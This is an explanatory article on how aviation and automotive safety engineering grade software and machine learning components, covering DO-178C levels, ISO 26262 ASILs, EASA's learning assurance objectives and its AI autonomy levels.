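# Grading the assurance of machine learning components by criticality and autonomy

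## What is an assurance level, and how is one assigned?

An assurance level is a grade that safety engineers give a system or component, based mainly on the harm its failure could cause. The grade determines how much evidence the developer must produce before a regulator or customer accepts the component. In aircraft, software that moves the control surfaces gets the strictest grade and a long list of checks, while software that plays films to passengers gets the loosest grade and no required checks. Aviation has graded software this way since the 1980s, and carmakers do something similar under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles.

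The aviation and automotive industries both now want to use machine learning, where a developer fits a model's behavior to data instead of writing it as instructions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, published its first guidance for such components in December 2021. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars, followed in December 2024. AI companies and governments have also begun sorting the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, into tiers. Those tiers depend on what a model can do, whereas an aviation or automotive level depends on where a component is used and who could be hurt if it goes wrong.

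### Failures have rates, design errors do not

Much of classical aircraft safety analysis consists of calculations with measured failure rates. An engineer with records from a few thousand identical hydraulic pumps can calculate how often one wears out, say once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft has two such pumps and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion.

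A design error in software is present in every copy from the start. If a programmer gets a formula wrong, two redundant computers running that software will meet the triggering condition at the same time and fail together, so multiplying their failure rates gives a low but meaningless probability that both will fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, distinguishes errors from failures in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It classifies a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

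A design error causes failures at some rate, because the conditions that trigger it occur at some rate. But nobody can look up the rate for an undiscovered error, and an engineer who discovered the error would fix it. Testing can't practically measure that rate against the strictest targets either. The FAA's target for the worst failures is about one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so a thousand test rigs running continuously would need more than a century to run that many hours.

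The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple equipment. It acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex or highly integrated systems, because engineers cannot determine every possible system state, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The developer may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The severity of the possible harm determines how rigorous that work must be.

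An assurance level therefore prescribes how much care to take in development, in proportion to the potential harm, where reliability can't be measured. Automotive engineers make the same distinction. Molly O'Brien, a safety engineer at the certification company exida, writes in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025) that the consensus in her field is to analyze hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. Whether the extra care makes a system more reliable is a separate and harder question.

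### From harm to a level in aviation

Assigning an assurance level begins with the aircraft's functions, well before anyone chooses a component. For each function, such as slowing the aircraft after landing, engineers work out what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. Each outcome is called a failure condition. Engineers must also consider the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events, because losing the brakes on a wet runway is more dangerous than losing them at the gate.

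The FAA sorts failure conditions into five severity classes and sets a maximum probability for each. The table summarizes this scheme and adds the development assurance level (DAL) for each class.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
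| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
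| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The probability is an average over the whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the lifetime of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The billionth in the top row is derived from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that equally among 100 failure conditions capable of causing a fatal accident gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure of 100 for a typical large aircraft is an assumption that makes the division easy.

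The FAA treats these targets as guidelines and lets a calculated figure exceed them by a factor of about three in the two most severe classes. It also says that meeting them may not be enough. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that could do harm only in extremely rare conditions. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the chance that a pilot or mechanic makes a mistake, so applicants have to show by other means that the crew will notice a warning and have time to act on it. Design error is treated in much the same way.

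Engineers then allocate the level to parts of the system, following ARP4754B, an industry guideline from the standards body SAE International. As the toolmaker LDRA summarizes the process, they derive a DAL from the severity of the failure conditions and allocate it to the subsystems that carry out the hardware and software requirements. The level assigned to a particular piece of hardware or software is its item development assurance level, or IDAL. Separate standards then apply to the item, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronics. A designer who backs up one item with an independent one may be able to justify a lower level for an item than for the function it serves. The process requires some judgment, and in June 2026 SAE published a supplement, *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), for the parts that practitioners might need explained.

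Because the level comes from the function, identical technology can receive very different grades. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a small machine learning system that identifies the type of lamp plugged into an aircraft computer by comparing the lamp's electrical response with laboratory measurements. The system gets DAL D in ordinary cabin lighting and DAL A in emergency lighting, so the developer must provide different evidence for each use, even though the networks can be the same. If the cabin version fails to find any lamps, safety does not suffer, because the emergency lighting still gives enough light. The same failure in the emergency version is unacceptable, so the paper's design adds redundant and dissimilar parts to guard against it.

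Air traffic management grades its ground software on a separate scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1 (the strictest) to 4. EASA's concept paper on machine learning applications treats DAL and SWAL as counterparts. In both domains, the safety criticality of the application determines the level, but the regulations differ.

### What the level changes in ordinary software work

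DO-178C sets out the work required at each lettered assurance level. The US standards body RTCA published the original DO-178 in 1982 and completed the present version in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace the five-letter scale to the 1992 revision, which added levels and tied them to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on an aircraft.

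DO-178C sets objectives, each of which is one thing the developer must show, for example that the software's requirements comply with those of the system around it. Regulators accept DO-178C as a means of compliance, which is a way to show that a design meets the rules. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a developer who uses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the assigned level. A developer may propose another method, but must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

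Some objectives also require independence, which the software company Ansys describes as verification of an item by someone who did not produce it. The counts below are from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

| Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

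Going from level D to C adds 36 objectives, while going from B to A adds only two. Above C, the largest increase is in checking by a second person, which applies to 8 objectives at C, 21 at B and 33 at A.

The big step from Level D to Level C comes because the developer must start to account for the inside of the program. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning behind each level. At Level D, the developer must show that the high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs, and that the finished program, running on its target computer, satisfies them and copes with abnormal inputs. From Level C, the developer must also justify the software architecture and the detailed, low-level requirements from which programmers write code. Similarly, EASA does not include the source code of Level D software in the approved design data.

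Test coverage shows what the later steps add. For example, a line of code might deploy the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, so one test has to deploy the reversers and another has to leave them stowed. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. This is little work for two conditions, but it becomes a serious expense in a program with thousands of decisions, some of them containing six or seven conditions.

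Holloway and Graydon make two observations that matter for anyone who wants to borrow the scheme. First, DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right. Software can satisfy its requirements perfectly and still fail to do its job if those requirements do not properly reflect what the system needed. Second, the text rarely explains why a given set of objectives should be enough for a given level. When they looked for the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, they often found none and had to write in a placeholder amounting to "these objectives are sufficient for Level D." The lists of objectives hold a great deal of professional experience, but they contain no derivation that could be reworked when the technology changes.

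The failure rate in the probability column applies to the failure condition, which may require several things to go wrong together. Rapita Systems, like others, prints the rate next to the software level, so it can be misread as meaning that Level A software fails at most once in a billion hours. The software's part of the evidence comes from the 71 objectives, none of which includes a failure rate.

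### How a hazard in a car gets its grade

ISO 26262 uses grades called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. ASIL D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Below A is QM (quality management), which means a company's ordinary quality processes suffice. Under Part 3 of the standard (ISO, 2018), engineers identify hazards and driving situations, classify the hazardous events, and then write a safety goal for each.

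To assign the level, engineers rate exposure and controllability as well as severity. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the driver or others nearby could still avoid the harm.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
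| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The standard uses a lookup table to turn the three ratings into a grade. When every rating is at least 1, the table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10, the maximum, gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step on any scale therefore moves the grade by one letter, and a potentially fatal hazard can still be graded QM if it is rare enough and easy enough to escape. Aviation has no equivalent, because the severity class already includes the crew's ability to cope, and a catastrophic condition stays catastrophic however rarely the aircraft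 flies in the conditions that produce it.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) assessed a generic system for the US road safety regulator. The system steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. One hazard was that it steers too little and the car leaves the road. They considered a car traveling on a divided highway at 100 to 130 kilometers per hour under partial automation, where the car handles steering and speed and the driver is supposed to supervise. They assumed that the driver was not paying attention.

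The car would probably hit a rigid obstacle beside the road, which may kill someone, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, so exposure is E4. An inattentive driver will probably not recover in time, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which gives a grade of ASIL D. The team repeated this for 48 driving scenarios and, as the standard requires, gave the hazard the highest grade from any of them. The resulting safety goal is to prevent steering that is insufficient to keep the car on the road. This goal is graded ASIL D, and so are the requirements derived from it for the sensors, controller and power supply.

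The team then assumed an attentive driver, and the same hazard dropped to ASIL B. In the scenario above, with severity and exposure unchanged, that requires a controllability of C1 or better. The vehicle and its steering are the same, so the two-level drop depends on a judgment about human attention. The evidence for that judgment was thin. In one study, distracted drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while other studies put the time to refocus on the road nearer to ten seconds. For cars that might have no steering wheel, Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to rate controllability, so they chose C3 to be cautious.

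The grade can also depend on which system is being analyzed. An unintended swerve may rate lower as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the analyst of the brakes assumes that the steering still works. An ASIL is therefore a property of a hazard in a given situation, for a particular system. The phrase "an ASIL D chip" is shorthand for a chip whose developer has produced the evidence that an ASIL D use would need.

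According to O'Brien, a higher ASIL demands more stringent design and validation work and a lower calculated probability of hardware failure. The numerical requirement applies only to hardware, as it does in aircraft.

### Why a trained model does not fit

All of this software work assumes that a person wrote the program to satisfy a requirement and that another person can trace the connection. If the requirement is to sound an alarm below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the lines that do it, and can also check which requirement any given line serves. A neural network trained to recognize runways has no such lines. Its behavior depends on what may be millions of numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusted to fit example images, and no particular weight stands for "runway." O'Brien lists standard checks that do not carry over directly, including tracing requirements to implementation,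 code coverage, static code analysis and unit testing. In a simple network, for example, nearly every instruction runs on every input, so one photograph can give full statement coverage and show almost nothing about how the network will treat the next photograph. Luettig and colleagues trace the problem to the use of data to specify behavior. A gap in the training images is in effect a gap in the requirements, and a code review will not find it.

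EASA uses learning assurance for machine learning and defines it much like development assurance, as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that people have found and corrected errors. In learning assurance, the errors are those of a data-driven learning process, and the result must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalization and robustness. Generalization means performing adequately on operational data the model has never seen, and robustness means performing adequately in all foreseeable conditions. EASA applies the definition to the AI/ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software items that contains the model and the conventional processing before and after it.

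The operational design domain (ODD) sets the boundary of "foreseeable conditions" by stating the conditions in which a component is designed to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which it considers too coarse for choosing training data. For example, a landing aid might have an operational domain of daylight approaches to paved runways, but the ODD of its vision model would also have to cover details such as sun angle, camera height and worn runway markings. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and how to prepare them, and later to monitor whether the inputs in service still resemble those data.

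The boundary matters because a trained model, unlike conventional code, has an error rate that can be measured on test data, but that rate is reliable only insofar as the test data match operating conditions. O'Brien gives the relation as λ_O = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x). The failure rate in operating domain O is the sum of the failure rates in each context x, weighted by how often that context occurs there. For example, a model might misread one image in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. If fog makes up 5% of operation, the model errs about six times in 10,000 images. At an airport with fog half the time, the same model with the same weights errs about 50 times in 10,000.

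For applications of this kind, EASA keeps the existing scales and still assigns a DAL or SWAL based on the application's criticality. However, it had to write a new list of objectives for each level.

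## How does criticality change what an aviation machine learning component must show?

EASA set out that list in March 2024, in Chapter D of the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Most of the chapter is a table whose rows are objectives, such as splitting the data into separate training, validation and test sets, and whose columns are assurance levels. The table has about 130 rows, compared with 72 in the first issue in 2021. Most of the new rows concern how people and AI systems work together, so they relate more to the machine's role than to the harm a failure could cause.

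The objectives are still guidance, which EASA can bring into individual certification projects. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The third issue, which EASA opened for comment until August, adds more autonomous systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). In September 2026, the second issue was still the latest final version.

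### Five columns and three settings

The columns line up three scales, so that one list can serve both aircraft and the ground systems that direct them. Besides DAL and SWAL there is AL, a scale for ground software that comes from the standard ED-109A. (AL is short for "assurance level," but here it means only this one scale.)

| Column | Aircraft (DAL) | Ground (AL) | Ground (SWAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
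| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | – |
| 3 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | D | 5 | 4 |

The DAL and SWAL scales do not match exactly, since DAL B and SWAL 3 each have no equivalent on the other scale. DAL E has no column.

For each objective and column in the table, EASA specifies whether the developer should satisfy the objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. For example, if the objective is to check the labels on a set of runway photographs, someone other than the labeler has to do the checking in the first case, the labeler may do it in the second, and the developer can skip it in the third. A second set of marks in the table shows which objectives depend on the AI level, meaning how much authority the system has relative to its user.

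EASA prints the setting as a symbol in each cell of the table. Developers need to look it up for each objective because they can't infer it from the objective's wording or difficulty. The text around the table explains some of the logic. Developers need to complete the safety assessment (SA-01) and the classification (CL-01) to use the table, because these produce the assurance level and the AI level it requires. Complying with data protection law (ET-03) is a legal duty however harmless the component is. EASA also refers to "challenging objectives" that apply at the highest levels of criticality and for which it has no accepted means of compliance yet.

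Objectives can also be inapplicable for reasons unrelated to level. Luettig and colleagues found that many of the concept paper's objectives did not apply to their lamp identifier, because EASA wrote them for systems with a human user and the identifier has none.

### Safety assessment and requirements

In the safety assessment, the developer works out how the model's errors could contribute to each failure condition and chooses metrics for those errors. One of EASA's worked examples is Daedalean's visual landing system, which finds runways in camera images and guides the pilot toward them. The example uses two kinds of metric, the first of which covers whether the model finds runways at all. If 1,000 images contain a runway and the model finds 950 of them, its recall is 95%. If it also reports 10 runways that aren't there, its precision is 950 out of 960, or about 99%.

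The second covers how well the model places a box around the runway. Jaccard distance is the fraction of the area covered by the predicted and true boxes that lies in only one of them. If two boxes of 100 square units overlap by 80, they cover 120 together, and 40 of that lies in only one box, so the distance is one third.

EASA expects developers to feed measured performance back into the safety assessment, once for the trained model (LM-09) and again for the version that will run on the aircraft (IMP-08). Conventional software has no such step. The developer also decides what data to record in service (SA-02) and sets thresholds for checking that the design assumptions still hold (SA-03). For example, if the assessment assumed fog on 5% of approaches, a threshold might trigger a review when the fleet encounters fog on 8%.

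The next objectives, DA-01 to DA-10, cover requirements. The developer plans the learning assurance process, then writes down what the AI/ML constituent must do, the parameters of its ODD, and the required quality of its data. Someone then has to validate these requirements, which means confirming that they are the right ones, and later verify that the finished constituent meets them. Developers must also report any derived requirement, which arises during the work and does not come directly from the system above. For example, if engineers decide that the network needs images of at least a certain brightness, the safety assessors need to know, because a dark runway is then a hazard.

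EASA lets developers choose the method for most of this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation (2025)* proposes a method for defining the ODD, using a tabular language and a step-by-step process for moving from the system's operating conditions to those of the constituent. The test case was a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of precalculated advice. The process produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same use. The method covers only a subset of EASA's objectives, so a developer who followed it would still have to produce most of the evidence.

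### Data

EASA lists eight parameters to guide data collection for the landing system: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Dividing each parameter into five bands gives 5⁸ combinations, or about 390,000. Some never occur, but few projects would have several photographs of each one that does. The developer therefore has to argue that the data are complete and representative enough, as defined by the data quality requirements (DA-04).

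Objectives DM-01 to DM-08 cover collecting, labeling, preparing and checking the data. In the landing system, people mark the four corners of the runway in every image. Reviewers then check the labels by hand and by statistical sampling under ISO 2859-1, a standard for batch inspection. Several people label and validate independently, so that the network does not learn one person's habits.

Objective DM-06 is to divide the data into three sets. The developer fits the model to the training set, compares candidate models on the validation set, and keeps the test set for a final check. Here "independence" refers to the data, while in the table's first setting it refers to the people checking. The landing system needs both kinds. One group creates the test set and another creates the training and validation sets, and the developers cannot see the test set while they work. The data are also split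 by runway, so the test set includes some runways that the network hasn't seen from any approach. Testing a model on frame 501 of a landing would reveal very little if it had trained on frame 500.

Under DM-08, once the final model has passed its tests on the aircraft hardware, the developer confirms that the ODD and all three data sets were appropriate. EASA calls this "verification of verification" and sees it as a source of confidence that the model has no unintended behavior. It partly serves the purpose that code coverage serves in ordinary software.

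### Generalization, stability and robustness

Most of the mathematical difficulty is in the learning objectives, LM-01 to LM-16. Several require only good records, such as a description of the model's architecture (LM-01) and the results of training (LM-05). Others require evidence that researchers only partly know how to provide.

Two of them (LM-07 and LM-08) concern bias and variance. A model with high bias is too simple for its task and makes the same mistakes whatever data it trains on. A model with high variance fits its training examples too closely, so a different sample of photographs would have produced a substantially different model. EASA suggests estimating both by retraining on different portions of the data. For the selected model, it proposes a cruder measure, the mean and statistical variance of the error on the training set. This variance describes how one model's errors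 are spread across images, not how much the model would change with new data, which is the usual meaning.

The next step is to put a number on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. Under LM-04 the developer provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds," and under LM-14 verifies them with the test set. A bound of this kind is a statement that, with a stated confidence, the true error rate across the ODD is within some margin of the measured one. For a test set, the standard result is Hoeffding's inequality:

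P(|E_test − E_out| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

E_test is the error rate on n independent test examples, E_out is the error rate over all the inputs the model will receive, and ε is the margin between them. With 10,000 examples, we can be 99% confident that the two rates differ by no more than about 1.6 percentage points. A measured error rate of 1% therefore supports a claim that the error rate over all inputs is at most about 2.6%. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples.

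The inequality assumes that the test images are independent. Ten thousand frames from landings on 50 runways may behave more like 50 independent examples than 10,000, because a model that misreads a runway in one frame will probably misread it in the next. With n = 50, the margin grows to 23 percentage points, which would be too wide to be useful for a landing aid. The inequality also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the flights.

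LM-04 is harder still, because the developer proposes the bound before using the test set. Classical learning theory limits the gap between training error and true error to an amount roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d measures the model's capacity to fit arbitrary data and n is the number of training examples. With 100,000 training images and a capacity of one million, the square root is about 3, so the theory guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 300 percentage points above the training error. This guarantee is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Later theory does better in some cases, but in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expect developers to combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on varied and difficult data. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, manufacturers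 that would have to produce this evidence.

EASA expects the objectives for these bounds, LM-04 and LM-14, to be harder to satisfy with unsupervised learning, where the model finds patterns in unlabeled data. It gives this as one of its main reasons for initially limiting unsupervised learning to constituents with items at DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. EASA therefore accepts more uncertainty about generalization where a failure would do little harm.

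LM-11 concerns the stability of the learning algorithm. The developer changes something about training that should not matter, such as the random starting weights or a few of the labels, and checks whether the resulting model changes much. For example, an engineer could train ten runway detectors that differ only in their starting weights. All ten might score 98% on the test set but disagree about wet runways, which are rare in it. The behavior of the chosen detector on wet runways would then depend on its random starting weights, and its test score would not reveal this.

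Learning theory links this to generalization. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing any one training example changes the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, by at most β on any input. The average gap between training error and true error is then at most β. A developer who could prove a small β would also make progress on LM-04, but such proofs are scarce for large neural networks, so in practice the evidence is likely to come from repeated training.

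LM-12 covers a different property, the stability of the trained model. With the weights fixed, a small change in the input, such as sensor noise, should change the output only slightly. EASA treated the two kinds of stability as one objective in 2021, then separated them in the second issue. The separation makes sense because a model can respond smoothly to noise even if another training run would have produced a quite different model. The developer should check stability throughout the ODD, including unusual cases at its edges.

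Robustness (LM-13) covers adverse conditions. EASA anticipates tests with difficult cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera, and with inputs outside it. It also anticipates adversarial cases, which testers build to provoke a wrong answer without starting from a requirement. For example, an optimization program can search for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misplace the runway, and the developer can add the altered images to the training data.

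In some cases a developer can go further and prove that no such change exists. The proof would show that the network's output stays within an acceptable tolerance for every image x′ whose pixels differ from those of image x by at most r. This is stronger than any number of tests because it covers every variation up to that size, but it does so only around one image. EASA notes that formal methods currently seem limited to such local evaluations. The landing system takes color images of 512 by 512 pixels with 8 bits per color, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible inputs. Most of these are noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to cover one neighborhood at a time.

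### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers train models on large computers and then convert them to run on much smaller ones. They may round the weights to fewer digits, remove connections that contribute little, or rewrite the network in another format. EASA assigns any optimization that could change the model's behavior to the learning stage (LM-06), and the developer should assess it before testing the trained model. Later transformations are acceptable only if they preserve behavior within stated tolerances (IMP-04 and IMP-06).

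The developer then repeats much of the testing on the inference model, the version that will run on board. They evaluate it on the same test set (IMP-08) and check its stability and robustness (IMP-09 and IMP-10). They run requirements-based tests (IMP-11) on the target hardware, and again with the real sensors and neighboring systems connected.

Under objective IMP-05, the developer turns the inference model into software or hardware using suitable development assurance. For software, EASA expects developers to follow the existing guidance based on DO-178C. Criticality therefore affects both how EASA's new objectives apply and how much ordinary software assurance the code around and beneath the model needs. EASA considers conventional chips covered by existing hardware guidance, but says that graphics processors, which run most neural networks on the ground, will need their own guidance.

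### Monitoring and extra protection

Even a well-tested model is reliable only for inputs like those in its tests. EXP-04 to EXP-08, which EASA groups under explainability, give the system ways to notice when this condition fails. Under EXP-04 the designer makes the system report how confident the constituent is in each output. Three monitors then use different information:

| Objective | What the system monitors | Example for a landing aid |
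|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Inputs are within the specified operating boundaries | The image is too dark, or unlike the training images |
| EXP-06 | Outputs are within the specified performance boundaries | The computed position jumps 200 meters between frames |
| EXP-07 | Confidence is at the specified level | The network finds a runway but is very uncertain where its corners are |

EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution, and the distribution is much harder to monitor. One line of code can check that brightness lies between two limits. But a photograph can have every parameter in range and still be unlike anything in the training set, such as one of a runway half covered by construction equipment. During development, the landing system uses a statistical discriminator to separate images that resemble its data from those that don't. A similar detector could run in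 flight.

Monitors also reject some good inputs. If a camera takes ten images a second during a three-minute approach, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand will raise a false alarm about twice per landing unless the designer filters its output over several frames. Too much filtering delays the real alarms. The input monitor still supports the generalization bound, because without it nobody would find out when flights stop resembling the test data.

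Finally, under SRM-01, the developer reviews all the evidence together and decides whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection. If it does, the developer adds one under SRM-02. This could be a conventional program that compares the camera-based result with satellite positioning and removes the guidance when they disagree. SRM-01 allows for the possibility that learning assurance and explainability may leave gaps that more testing of the model cannot close.

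### A landing aid at DAL C and DAL D

Daedalean's landing system illustrates what a change of level would mean in practice. EASA describes it as a system for small private aircraft landing on hard-surface runways in clear daytime weather. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. The system recognizes the runway and displays how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, much as a radio landing system does. The pilot makes every decision.

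For its worked example, EASA assumes that the system could contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous. That would normally mean DAL B, which EASA does not initially accept for machine learning. We therefore compare DAL C with DAL D through two hypothetical, less dangerous uses of the same camera and network. The first displays approach guidance only where other instruments and the view outside would quickly expose an error, so its worst failure is Major. The second only draws a box around the runway to help the pilot spot it from a distance, so its worst failure is Minor.

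The designer of the first version could not lower its assurance level to DAL D by adding an independent backup. That sometimes works for a conventional item, but EASA does not allow any reduction in level for items inside an AI/ML constituent.

| | Approach guidance, DAL C | Runway marker, DAL D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst failure condition | Major | Minor |
| Learning methods within EASA's guidance | Supervised | Supervised or unsupervised |
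| DO-178C objectives for the software | 62 | 26 |
| Software design the developer must justify | Architecture and detailed requirements | High-level requirements |
| Code that tests must execute | Every statement | No minimum |

The second row does not affect this product, because people label its images. The last three rows matter a great deal for the conventional software that processes the images and filters the results, but much less for the network, where running a single photograph can satisfy statement coverage.

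Two attempts to apply DO-178C to machine learning components show the same difference between criticality levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications (2022)* concludes that a machine learning component can satisfy the Level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between conventional and machine learning software development.

*Runway Sign Classifier (2023)* attempts DAL C for a network that reads airport signs, and runs into the familiar problems with traceability and code coverage. The paper omits coverage of the network's code and relies on protection built into the system's architecture. It also compares the DO-178C objectives with an earlier version of the EASA guidance and flags several that have no counterpart as possible gaps in the guidance. That version was therefore not a complete replacement for the DO-178C objectives.

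How much the DAL D developer saves on the learning side depends on which objectives Chapter D leaves to discretion in that column, because some take far more work than others. Describing the network's architecture takes little work for a team that designed it, but a generalization bound could take up most of the budget. If each runway counts as one independent example, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,060 test runways for a margin of five percentage points at 99% confidence. If the model makes no errors on the test runways, a more specific calculation shows that 90 are enough to claim, at the same confidence, that it fails on fewer than 5% of runways. Even 90 runways would require a large flight test program for a small company, and a failure rate of up to 5% is not very reassuring.

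A neural network has already gone through an agreed process at DAL D in the US. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of a slower algorithm. (Cofer works for Collins.) The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records an agreed means of compliance for one project. The requirements were not relaxed even though the network was a small part of a larger system. Collins chose a low-criticality function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to ask for while a mistake would do little harm.

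### How the draft industry standard grades

EASA sets objectives, but regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detailed methods, as they do with DO-178C. The standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019. *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 (2025)*, a presentation to the FAA of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot, so details may have changed.

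Much of the draft resembles the concept paper. It defines a machine learning constituent in nearly the same way as EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list its processes for requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation and verification. The existing software and hardware standards then apply to the finished model, but the developer must first show that the model still performs as it did after training, because testing a single software or hardware item cannot establish this.

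SAE International and EUROCAE explain that the draft standard also sets a developer's objectives and required documents according to the effect on system safety. They describe no second scale for the machine's autonomy, and they leave human factors and information security out of the first issue. A developer who used only this standard would therefore have no guidance on a large part of EASA's table, including the 34 objectives on human-AI teamwork and error management.

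The two also set different ceilings for ground components. Both stop at DAL C on aircraft, but on the ground the SAE International and EUROCAE draft goes up to AL 3 and SWAL 2, while EASA initially excludes both levels. EASA's exclusion is odd because its own table gives DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 identical objectives, yet aircraft components at DAL C are eligible for approval and air traffic control components at the equivalent levels are not. The draft is stricter than EASA in another respect, because it covers only supervised learning, even at the lowest level.

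A common standard would spare manufacturers from certifying the same product twice, but neither EASA nor the FAA has committed to this one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's rulemaking, and wants it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model.

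The FAA has instead described six measurable characteristics, and expects applicants to set requirements for each and prove that the deployed system meets them. They are the model's precision on the modeling data, its behavior inside and outside the ODD, its expected error in use, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and the completeness of the data. EASA covers similar ground with its objectives on performance, stability, generalization and data. A developer could complete every process step in a standard and still have a model that does poorly on the FAA's characteristics. The FAA would then presumably want the model improved rather than more process steps completed.

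## How does the machine's autonomy enter the grading?

A developer could use the same runway-finding network to show the runway on a display, make a recommendation to the pilot or land the aircraft automatically. Its test results would be the same in all three uses, but the pilot would have less and less chance to catch a mistake. EASA grades this difference on a second scale, the AI level, alongside the assurance level. Carmakers also have a scale for driving automation, but ISO 26262 does not use it to grade hazards. The US military combines autonomy and severity into a single grade.

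### EASA's AI levels

EASA's 2024 concept paper starts from a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides an operator's work into acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, any of which a machine can take over. EASA then considers how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

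The examples below for Levels 0, 1A and 3B are illustrations, and the others come from EASA.

| AI level | Who decides | Who acts | What the user can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decision involved | No action involved | No direct user | A model that cleans up sensor data in the background |
| 1A, augmentation | User | User | Everything | A display of how fast an aircraft will probably climb, for an air traffic controller |
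| 1B, assistance | User, with the system's support | User | Everything | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | User, or the system under the user's direction | System | Every decision and action | A landing system that continues or goes around at decision height |
| 2B, collaboration | Both | Both | Every action | A virtual co-pilot |
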